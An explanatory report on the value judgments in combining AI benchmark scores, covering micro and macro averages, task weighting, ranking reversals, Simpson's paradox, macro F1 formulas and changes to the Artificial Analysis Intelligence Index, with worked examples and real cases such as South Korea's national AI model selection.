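# Value judgments in how AI benchmarks combine scores

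## How does a table of test results become a single score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a method for scoring a system's answers. Developers and outside testers run language models on dozens of benchmarks, and they or others then combine the results into one number or ranking. Whoever combines them has to decide, for instance, how much coding should count relative to general knowledge, or whether a good result in English can make up for a poor one in Swahili. These are partly decisions about what matters and who counts, and they can change which model ranks first.

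Testers use the vocabulary of benchmarks loosely. In this report, an *item* is one question or problem, and a *task* is a set of items that a tester scores together, such as 150 programming problems. (Many testers call a single problem a "task".) A *suite* is a set of tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical publications, defines a *metric* as the mechanism for judging how far a model's outputs succeed, usually as a single number. A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by their scores. A *composite index* is a single number built from the results of several benchmarks. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many scores into one score or one ranking.

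Here is a small example, with invented numbers. Three models take a suite of three tasks, and scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 800 | 90 | 80 | 65 |
| Coding | 150 | 60 | 80 | 62 |
| Swahili questions | 50 | 30 | 35 | 60 |

Write s(m,t) for the score of model m on task t, so that s(B, coding) is 80. Let w(t) be the weight of task t, meaning its share of the total, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted mean of model m is then

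S(m) = Σ w(t) × s(m,t)

A weighted mean is the sum of the task scores, each multiplied by its task's weight. If the weights are all equal, this is the ordinary average, which *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prevailing approach in benchmarking. Each set of weights is a different aggregation rule, and many rules are not weighted means.

### From a graded answer to a rank

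Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, publishes the weights for its Intelligence Index, so readers can follow the arithmetic. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, which combines nine tasks in four categories.

The first step is to grade the model on each test. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions with open answers. A second language model checks each reply against the correct answer, and the task score is the share of questions that the tested model gets right at its first attempt. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model attempts each of 66 problems on a computer's command line three times, and each attempt either passes the automatic tests or fails. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, has a harsher rule that gives a model zero for an item if it breaks any guardrail (a condition it must leave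 intact), however many of the item's objectives it completed.

Some tasks don't produce a percentage. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, AI judges check the work against a list of criteria and also compare two models' files for the same assignment. The company turns the outcomes into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. To put the rating on the same scale as the other scores, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The reference model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, has a rating of 1,000, which becomes 0.25 in the index.

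The next step is to weight the results. Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General each make up 25% of the index, so the index is a plain average of the four category scores. Within Coding, FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%, a ratio of three to two. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their index scores, lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Rounding can produce small gaps like this, as can later changes to the published Elo ratings. Sorting the models by their totals gives the rank.

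The rule for combining scores can differ from level to level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted an index of risk in AI applications, on which 10 is the worst possible score. A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 on prepared prompts, 3.39 when testers tried to break it and 2.80 with ordinary users (NIST, 2025). The 3.39 matches the average of two scores one level down, 3.74 from expert annotators and 3.05 from the testers themselves. But the overall score is 6.30, the highest of the three, rather than their average of 4.16. The scores of the other two applications in the pilot follow the same pattern.

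### Why people want one number

People want a single score mostly because they have to choose a model. Eriksson and colleagues quote an earlier review by Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, who call ranking models by a single number "easy and actionable" because one picks the model at the top of the list. Buyers who need a model for a particular job can use a more specific score. Each index in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* covers one profession and weights capabilities by how often they come up in its work. The index for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge.

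Single numbers also make progress easy to report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. It also found that closed models led open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Such comparisons require a common scale. Companies have their own reasons to favor headline results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) finds that the state of the art is now largely defined by press releases and company blog posts, which use benchmarks chosen by the model's builder.

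Governments use scores to decide whom to support. South Korea began 2026 with a competition to select two national AI models by the end of the year, as AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026) reported. In August the ministry in charge eliminated the startup Motif Technologies, although Motif had the highest score of the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif objected, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry released them the same day, and Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives them in full:

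| Component | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert committee | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI startup executives | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

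The total works for deciding which models go through, but it is much less useful for understanding them. Motif's total of 65.8 does not show that it led on one component and came last on the other four. Mistral Large 4 has an index of 26, the same as a model scoring 26 in every category would have, but its Knowledge Work score is three times its Science score. That difference should matter a good deal to a laboratory looking for a research assistant. Gehrmann and colleagues similarly argue that understanding when and why a model fails matters much more than knowing its rank.

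### Measurement judgments and value judgments

Whether a test measures coding is a factual question that evidence can directly address. Researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim. Eriksson and colleagues describe a test that no choice of weights would have repaired. An image classifier achieved high accuracy at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with drains from the training data.

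How much coding should count toward the score is a value judgment. Even if everyone agreed that the 150 coding items in the invented example measure coding perfectly, and that the 50 Swahili items do the same for Swahili, they would still have to choose the weights. A software company and a Kenyan health service would choose differently, and neither would be mistaken about the models.

Motif's objections include both measurement and value questions. Motif asked whether the users had tested the models blind, since people might favor a famous brand. That is a measurement question, which an experiment could answer. Whether users' opinions should be worth 25 points out of 100 is a value question, and the ministry defended its answer by pointing to the project's goals, which include practical use as well as performance. Motif also protested that its 16-point lead over LG on the Artificial Analysis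 index had shrunk to about four points in the total. This is a complaint about the weight, though it looks like a technical one about conversion. The ministry had decided that the index was worth 25 points, so it multiplied a score out of 100 by one quarter.

Statistical reasons for a weight are sometimes hard to separate from value judgments. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark partly by how widely it spreads the scores of the ten best recent models, which is a statistical property, and partly by its relevance to finance, which depends on what a bank wants. A reader who sees only the combined weight can't tell how much of it comes from each. The invented Swahili task raises a similar problem. Its score is imprecise because it has only 50 items, which is a reason to give it less weight, but anyone who thinks Swahili speakers are badly served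 has a reason to give it more.

Even the measurement question involves some value judgments, because somebody has to define "coding" before anyone can check whether a test measures it. This is a serious difficulty for contested ideas. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of four fairness benchmarks whose makers had left terms like "stereotype" undefined. They also endorse the view that benchmarks always rest on "interwoven technical and normative decisions", which seems right as a description of practice. Separating the two where possible is still worthwhile, because better data can help with the technical decisions but can't settle the normative ones.

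Testers sometimes state the value judgment behind a combined score. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on workplace jobs, gives equal weight to six occupational domains, though human resources has 11 problems and the procurement and operations domain has 23. The paper argues that a system ready for production needs competence in every domain, which gives readers a specific reason they can dispute.

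### What counts as a reversal

A *reversal* occurs when two aggregation rules rank two models in opposite order from the same scores. In the invented example, each of the three models comes first under some commonly used rule applied to the same nine scores. Reversals also occur on real leaderboards. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that the same submissions can rank differently across benchmarks because the scoring rules determine which outcomes count and how much.

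In the Korean scores, last place depended on the weights as well as on the models. If the Artificial Analysis index were worth 50 points instead of 25, and the other four components shared the remaining 50 in their old proportions, Motif would come first with 59.6, ahead of Upstage with 59.0, SK Telecom with 58.7 and LG with 56.3. Motif takes the lead when the index has about 47% of the points. This doesn't show that the ministry chose badly, and Motif itself said that it was not trying to overturn the result.

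Rankings and scores can also move for reasons other than a change of rule, most obviously because of new tests, and it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. In early October 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported an index score of 38 for Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 under version 5.0. The score fell because the index changed, not because the model got worse. In version 5.0 Artificial Analysis dropped four tests, added three, moved to a harder subset of another and changed the weights, so comparing the two totals can't show the effect of the new weights alone.

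Rankings can also change when a grading error is fixed. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for checking answers to SciCode, a programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds, because some correct code ran too slowly to pass under the old limit. A model whose score rises after such a fix was scored too low before. Gordienko and colleagues show that adding a new model can also make two existing models swap places if the scoring rule uses only rank positions. This is not a reversal in the strict sense, because the rule stays the same.

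Scores are also noisy. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of AI agents that build 3D games, resampled its 77 problems at random 100,000 times to check how stable the ranking was. The leading group was fairly stable, but small gaps within it were less reliable. One of the cheaper systems near the top was only 1.30 points behind the best score.

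The invented example would have this problem too if it were real. A model that gets about a third of 50 questions right has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the five-point gap between A and B in Swahili could easily be luck. The comparison of rules treats the nine scores as exact.

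## Should every question count the same, or every task?

The simplest way to combine the three tasks in the invented example is to put all 1,000 items in one pile and report the share that each model gets right. This is the *micro average*. The alternative is to work out a score for each task first and then average those scores, which gives the *macro average*. If n(t) is the number of items in task t, N the number in the whole suite and T the number of tasks, then

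Micro(m) = Σ n(t) × s(m,t) / N

Macro(m) = Σ s(m,t) / T

The macro and micro averages are both weighted means of the task scores. The macro average gives every task the same weight, 1/T, while the micro average weights task t by its share of the items, n(t)/N. In the example, the micro average gives English 80% of the weight, coding 15% and Swahili 5%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
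| Micro average | 82.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Macro average | 60.0 | 65.0 | 62.3 |

Model A wins comfortably on the micro average and comes last on the macro average.

A micro average counts every question equally, so whoever collects the questions also sets the weight of each task, often without meaning to. Suppose the builder of this suite had found 400 coding problems instead of 150, and each model had solved the same share as before. B would then lead A by 78.2 to 78.0, even though neither the models nor the importance of coding had changed.

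This does not affect a macro average, but a macro average does depend on how the builder divides the questions into tasks. If the builder split the English questions into history, law and science, and each model kept its English score in all three, A would lead B by 72 to 71 on the macro average, while the micro average would stay the same.

### Item counts in real suites

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. According to Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), its scores featured prominently in evaluations of nearly all language models that year. The subjects vary widely in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 100 questions in abstract algebra and 1,534 in professional law. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13,232 MMLU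 questions in 56 subjects, leaving out "miscellaneous" because its questions were too varied to form a domain. The median subject had 173 questions. The two largest, professional law and moral scenarios, made up 18% of the questions but would have less than 4% of the weight in a macro average, which counts every subject equally.

Evaluators don't agree on which average to use. lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*, a documentation page for open-source testing software, gives micro averaging as the default and says that MMLU uses it. Meta reports macro averages unless it says otherwise. For the base versions of its Llama 3.1 models, the micro averages are in Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* and the macro averages in the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*:

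| Model (billions of parameters) | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4 | 85.2 |

The order is the same either way, and the differences are small, partly because models that do well in one MMLU subject tend to do well in the others. Across the 4,272 models in their data, Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.92 between the scores on two subjects. Still, 1.1 points can matter when models have similar scores. When Mai and Liang ran many models under standardized conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 66.8 and Gemma 7B scored 66.1. Anyone who compared one developer's micro average with another's macro average could easily rank such a pair in the wrong order. But the choice of average is probably one of the smaller reasons why published MMLU scores disagree, since these reruns differed from the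 developers' own figures by up to five points.

The labels aren't always reliable either. For the three instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a related test, Meta's model card lists scores of 48.3, 66.4 and 73.3, while Meta's evaluation notes list 47.0, 65.1 and 72.2, both labeled as micro averages. Unless the two documents describe different runs, at least one of them is wrong.

Leaving out subjects can matter more than the choice between micro and macro averages. Mai and Liang explain that HELM Lite, an earlier leaderboard from the same project, used only five of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Each has roughly 100 questions, so the two averages would be nearly the same. But the other 52 subjects, including law, had a weight of zero.

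Some suites average more than once. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) describes a test of 66 subjects that averages the subjects within each of four categories and then averages the categories. The humanities would get 9% of the weight if every question counted equally (1,763 of 20,118) and 11% if every subject did (seven of 66). Under the test's method, they get 25%. The category "Other" also gets 25% but has 8,939 questions, so a humanities question counts, on average, about five times as much as a question in "Other".

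SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, reports a micro average, the share of all problems solved. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 code repositories, but 850 of them (37%) come from Django, a framework for building websites. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have checked, Django's share rises to 231 problems, or 46%. The score therefore depends heavily on how well a model does on Django. A macro average, which counts each repository equally, would give too much weight to repositories with few problems. The Verified subset has only one problem from Flask, another web framework, and it would determine a twelfth of the score.

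The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark tests models that turn texts into lists of numbers, which software can search and compare. Its leaderboard shows two means, one over tasks and one over task types. The original English version had 56 tasks of seven types, including 15 retrieval tasks and a single summarization task. Averaging over tasks gives retrieval 27% of the weight and summarization under 2%, while averaging over task types gives each 14%. Someone choosing a model for a search engine would probably want the mean over tasks, because it gives retrieval more weight. Publishing both at least lets readers see when the choice between them matters.

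More sophisticated statistical methods still involve this choice. Xie and colleagues argue that raw totals are not an equitable summary when subjects differ so much in length. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. They estimate a separate ability for each subject, and define general ability as the set of values that lies closest, on average, to the subject abilities. Because each subject counts once in that average, the method involves the same value judgment as a macro average, though it handles measurement error far better.

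### ImpactBench: one set of conversations, two averages

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published both kinds of average for the same results. ImpactBench tests whether chatbots behave in ways that are good for their users, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. 460 criteria are positive, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning. The other 349 are negative. They describe harmful behavior, such as encouraging excessive engagement, which a model must avoid to pass. For each criterion, a simulated user held six conversations with each of ten models, 48,540 in total, and another model judged whether the behavior occurred.

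The main results pool the conversations, so a benchmark with more criteria counts for more. Two sources, a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply 183 of the 349 negative criteria. They therefore decide more than half of the pooled score for avoiding harm. As a check, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also gave each benchmark equal weight. On the positive criteria, all ten models kept their places. On the negative criteria, the leader stayed in front but the next three models reversed their order:

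| Model | Pooled conversations | Equal benchmark weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 (1st) | 63.3 (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 (2nd) | 58.5 (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 (3rd) | 58.6 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 (4th) | 59.3 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 (5th) | 55.9 (5th) |

Further down, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B also swapped places. In all, four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Luna went from 2.7 points ahead of Sonnet to 0.8 behind, so its advantage must have come mainly from the larger benchmarks. The new order is not very secure, since less than a point separates second from fourth.

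Neither average is clearly better here. The Stanford taxonomy has 109 negative criteria because its makers drew up a long list of harms, which is a poor reason to give it 31% of the weight in the pooled score. But two other benchmarks have only one negative criterion each, so if all benchmarks are weighted equally, the six conversations that test a model on one of these count for as much as the 654 that test it on the Stanford list. Equal weighting also gives more weight to subjects that several benchmarks cover. Five of the 25 benchmarks with negative criteria deal with users' autonomy and independent thinking, so that subject gets 20% of the weight, compared with 13% in the pooled score.

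Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time, which amounts to setting its weight to zero. On the positive criteria, Terra led Luna by 75.1 to 74.9, but dropping either KORA or the Stanford taxonomy put Luna ahead. The 95% confidence interval for that 0.2-point lead ran from −1.3 to 1.7, so the models are better described as tied, with the weights determining which ranked first. On the negative criteria, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed ahead whichever benchmark was left out.

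### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can cause a stranger problem when models answer different questions. In this invented case, model D is better than model E on easy questions and also on hard ones, yet E has a far higher pooled score:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |
| Model E | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

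Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because D faced mostly hard questions and E mostly easy ones, so the pooled score reflects the mix of questions as well as the models. D has the higher macro average, 67.5 to E's 60. A buyer who would give either model the same work should prefer D.

The paradox can't occur when all the models take the same items and the evaluator counts every item. Each task then has the same weight for every model, so a model that is better on every task must have the higher total. The disagreement over A and B comes from an ordinary difference in weights, since A is better at English and B is better at the other two tasks.

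Evaluators sometimes score models on different mixes of questions without noticing. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that three excluded invalid answers on some tasks. On one of these tasks, the scoring software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%, but it would have scored 0.2% if all 1,000 answers had been counted. An evaluator who pooled only the valid answers across several tasks would be comparing models on different sets of questions, which is how Simpson's paradox arises. A macro average would not help, since it would give the 100% full weight. The evaluator has to count every item for every model, or at least report how many answers were invalid.

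### Averaging over classes, and the two macro F1 scores

The same choice comes up within a single task that sorts items into classes. If a moderation filter labels 950 harmless posts and 50 harmful ones all as harmless, its accuracy is 95%. Accuracy is a micro average, so the larger class dominates it. The macro average is 50%, the mean of 100% correct on harmless posts and 0% on harmful ones.

Researchers who want rare classes to count as much as common ones often report a score called macro F1. For a class c, the *precision* P(c) is the share of items labeled c that really belong to c, and the *recall* R(c) is the share of items belonging to c that the system finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that the literature uses two different formulas under the same name. With n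 classes, and with P̄ and R̄ for precision and recall averaged over the classes, these are:

Averaged F1 = (1/n) × Σ 2P(c)R(c) / (P(c) + R(c))

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Averaged F1 and the F1 of averages are equal when precision equals recall in every class. Otherwise the F1 of averages can be higher, by almost 0.5 at most, but it is never lower. One of Opitz and Burst's examples comes close to this limit. A classifier sorts 100 items of class a and 10,100 of class b. It labels all the a items correctly, but also labels 10,000 of the b items as a. Class a then has perfect recall and 1% precision, while class b has perfect precision and 1% recall. Averaged F1 is 0.02, which seems about right for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time. But the F1 of averages is 0.50, because it combines the high recall on one class with the high precision on the other.

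Gaps this large occur only when errors are very lopsided. In Opitz and Burst's simulations with less extreme errors, the two scores differed by up to about two percentage points. But the choice of formula can still change which classifier ranks higher. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier toward one class raised its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowered its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

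Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, since people usually choose macro F1 to treat classes equally. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the F1 of averages as arguably truer to the name, because its last step is a harmonic mean, but harder to interpret and impossible to break down by class. Both formulas remain in use. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview, defines macro F1 as the F1 of averages. *L-VITeX* (2024), a paper on terrain exploration, defines it in words as the F1 of averages but gives the equation for averaged F1.

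### When each average is the better choice

The micro average is easiest to justify when the items are a fair sample of real use. If a company draws 1,000 messages at random from its customer service inbox, the micro average estimates the share of messages the model will handle correctly. A macro average over topics would give a complaint that arrives once a month the same weight as one that arrives every hour. That may be reasonable if the rare complaint is serious, but then it is better to choose the weights deliberately than to derive them from the number of topics.

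Most suites do not sample questions in proportion to real use. The number of law questions in MMLU is weak evidence of how often people ask models about law, and Django's share of SWE-bench does not show how programmers spend their time. For such suites, the macro average is usually the better default, provided that users would recognize the tasks as separate and roughly equal in importance. Both averages have problems with the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited. Pooling all 48,662 questions would give one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, 62% of the weight. Averaging the 23 tasks would count vulnerability scoring and attacker attribution twice, because two of the benchmarks test both.

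Some evaluation code offers a compromise, weighting each task by the logarithm of its number of questions. In the invented example, this puts B ahead of A by 68.7 to 65.3. It reduces the effect of very large tasks, but it is hard to think of a user for whom a task's importance grows with the logarithm of its number of questions.

The macro average is also noisier, because it gives more weight to small tasks with imprecise scores. If the items in the invented example were random samples from each task, A's micro average would have a standard error of 1.1 points and its macro average one of 2.6. A's lead over B on the micro average would be fairly secure, while B's five-point lead on the macro average could be luck. Writing more Swahili questions would make the macro average more precise without changing its weights, but it would also increase Swahili's weight in the micro average.

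## How much should each task and each kind of error count?

An evaluator can choose the weights directly instead of letting the number of questions or tasks determine them. The chosen weights set an exchange rate between tasks. If one test counts for 15% of an index and another for 5%, a model that loses one point on the first can offset the loss by gaining three on the second. In general, one point on task t is worth w(t)/w(u) points on task u.

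Weights are easier to judge as trade-offs between scores than as percentages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 15% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and 5% to AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows. Artificial Analysis converts every 20 Elo points on AA-Briefcase into one point, so 20 more Elo points on projects make up for a score three percentage points lower on workflows. An office manager could have an opinion about that trade-off, but few people have a view on whether the weights should be 15% and 5%.

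In the invented example, A is ten points better than B in English, while B is 20 points better in coding and five points better in Swahili. If coding and Swahili have equal weights, A scores higher overall only when English has more than about 56% of the total weight. Ranking A first under those weights therefore means judging that English matters more than the other two tasks combined.

### Equal weights and repeated tests

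Equal weights count a point on one test the same as a point on any other. That may be reasonable, but it needs a defense as much as counting one test's points three times as much does. Equal weights also make the result depend on which tests are included. Suppose the builder of the invented suite adds a second Swahili test, and each model gets the same score on it as on the first. Swahili's share of the macro average rises from a third to a half. Model C, which trailed B by 62.3 to 65.0, now leads by 61.8 to 57.5, although nobody decided that Swahili should matter more.

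Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect using developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they added four exact copies and recomputed the ranking. Models moved 5.9 places on average when ranked by the plain mean of their standardized scores. They moved only 1.9 places under a more elaborate method that allows for each benchmark's difficulty but still weights all benchmarks equally.

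Lin and Lin then made similar benchmarks share their weight. Software compares the descriptions of benchmarks i and j and gives them a similarity k(i,j), which is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The weight of benchmark i, before scaling, is

u(i) = 1 / Σ k(i,j)

The sum runs over all benchmarks, including i itself, so a benchmark unlike any other has a weight of nearly 1, and five identical benchmarks get a weight of one fifth each. With these weights, the copies changed models' ranks by only 0.6 places on average, though in the worst case a model moved 44 places.

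Exact copies of a benchmark are an artificial case, but closely related benchmarks are common. When Lin and Lin added other testers' re-measurements of thirteen benchmarks, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under a refined version of their rule. The refined version compares a benchmark only with others reported for the same model. This matters because developers report scores on different benchmarks. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the simpler version did slightly worse than equal weighting.

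A second test of the same subject still helps because new questions make the measurement more precise, so it is usually sensible to keep the test and let it share the subject's weight. But Lin and Lin found that their weights did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation, so the case for them rests more on stability than on accuracy. Their rule also involves a value judgment, because it gives more weight to unusual benchmarks, and even a test of an obscure subject would get nearly full weight.

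### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the weights in its index four times in 2026, in January, June, September and October. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the June weights with version 4.1 and kept them in version 4.1.1 in August. The table compares the June weights with those from September and October. A held-out test is one whose questions or answers are private.

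| Test | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.2 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA (work from 44 occupations) | 20% | 10% | – |
| τ³-Banking (customer conversations) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | – | – | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 6% | 5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16% | 10% | 10% |
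| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | 5% |
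| Share of held-out tests | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The tests' relative weights changed considerably. One point on GDPval-AA counted as much as 3.3 points on CritPt in August, but only as much as one point in September. The contents of several tests that stayed in the index also changed. In version 5.0, for example, HLE-Diamond replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam.

The company said it made the June change to emphasize agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted the September version to be closer to real-world use. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it, and put more weight on held-out tests to make it harder for developers to train for the questions. The company described the held-out tests' new share, 40%, as double the old one, although their published weights for August add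 up to 18%. In an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, the co-founder George Cameron said that the index has to keep changing because models' abilities keep changing, and that it was natural for ranks to change too.

Keeping a test private is a good reason to trust its scores, but it does not make the test's subject more important. CritPt, whose solutions are private, went from 6% to 10% of the index in September, so research-level physics now counts for more. Perhaps it should, but that would need a reason other than the concern about gaming.

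The rankings changed as the index did. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes a September 3 text in which Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points, five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, under version 4.2, Astra was second, behind Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within days, with Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 48.

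In October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Under version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi's weights were not yet public, and the best downloadable models were 26 points behind.

These reversals can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the tests and grading changed at the same time. Version 4.2 added two tests, removed one, changed the weights of the rest, corrected answer keys and adjusted how the company calculated Elo ratings. Changes other than weights can also move scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed only the grading models and the edition of one test. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The published results don't show how much of Astra's rise came from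 the weights.

Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Kimi scored 34%. This new test has a weight of 15%, so it accounts for almost 4 points of the 12-point open-weight gap. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so moving 10 of those 15 percentage points of weight to that test would shrink the gap by at least 2.5 points without changing any test score. Six different models led at least one of the nine tests in October, so each of them would come first under some set of weights, even if only an extreme one.

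### Money and diversity as grounds for weights

Benchmark designers can use economic value to choose tests or to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's GDPval dataset uses it mainly for selection, drawing its tasks from 44 occupations in sectors that contribute heavily to US GDP. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation, and the company's methodology describes no further weighting by wages or output.

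Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, report results both ways. Their benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video games, for which they know what a human professional charged. If x(i) is 1 when an AI agent's work on project i is at least as good as the professional's and 0 otherwise, and c(i) is the price of the project, then

Automation rate = Σ x(i) / N

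Dollars earned = Σ c(i) × x(i)

The automation rate counts every project equally, while dollars earned weights each by its price. The choice could matter a lot, because the median price is $200 and the highest is over $10,000. An agent that completed one $10,000 project would have an automation rate of about 0.4%, while an agent that completed 24 projects at $200 each would have a rate of about 10% but earn less than half as much.

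Whether to weight projects by price or count them equally depends on the question. Prices are needed to estimate how much freelance income AI could replace, but a count of projects is better for estimating how many clients could use AI. Prices also measure importance imperfectly, because they depend on what the client can afford, and a leaflet for a village clinic may matter more than a logo that costs ten times as much.

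Evaluators can also weight problems so that no single kind dominates the score. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, groups similar problems into families. Its 2025 method weights each problem by 1/√n, where n is the number of problems in the family. A family of 100 problems therefore counts ten times as much as a family of one. It would count 100 times as much if all problems had equal weight, and the same if all families had equal weight.

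The argument for this compromise is that the hundredth variant of a problem still gives the evaluator some evidence, but much less than a new kind of problem would. This reasoning about evidence does little to establish which problems matter to anyone. In the invented example, weighting the three tasks by the square roots of their sizes leaves A and B almost tied, at 73.4 and 73.3, so a choice between them based on that rule would depend on the exponent.

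### Welfare, improvability and variance

Weights also influence what developers work on. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask which weights would do the most good if a developer trains its model to score well under them. They adapt an economic model of employment contracts. In their version, a benchmark designer publishes a weight for each item, and a developer then decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) or later fine-tuning.

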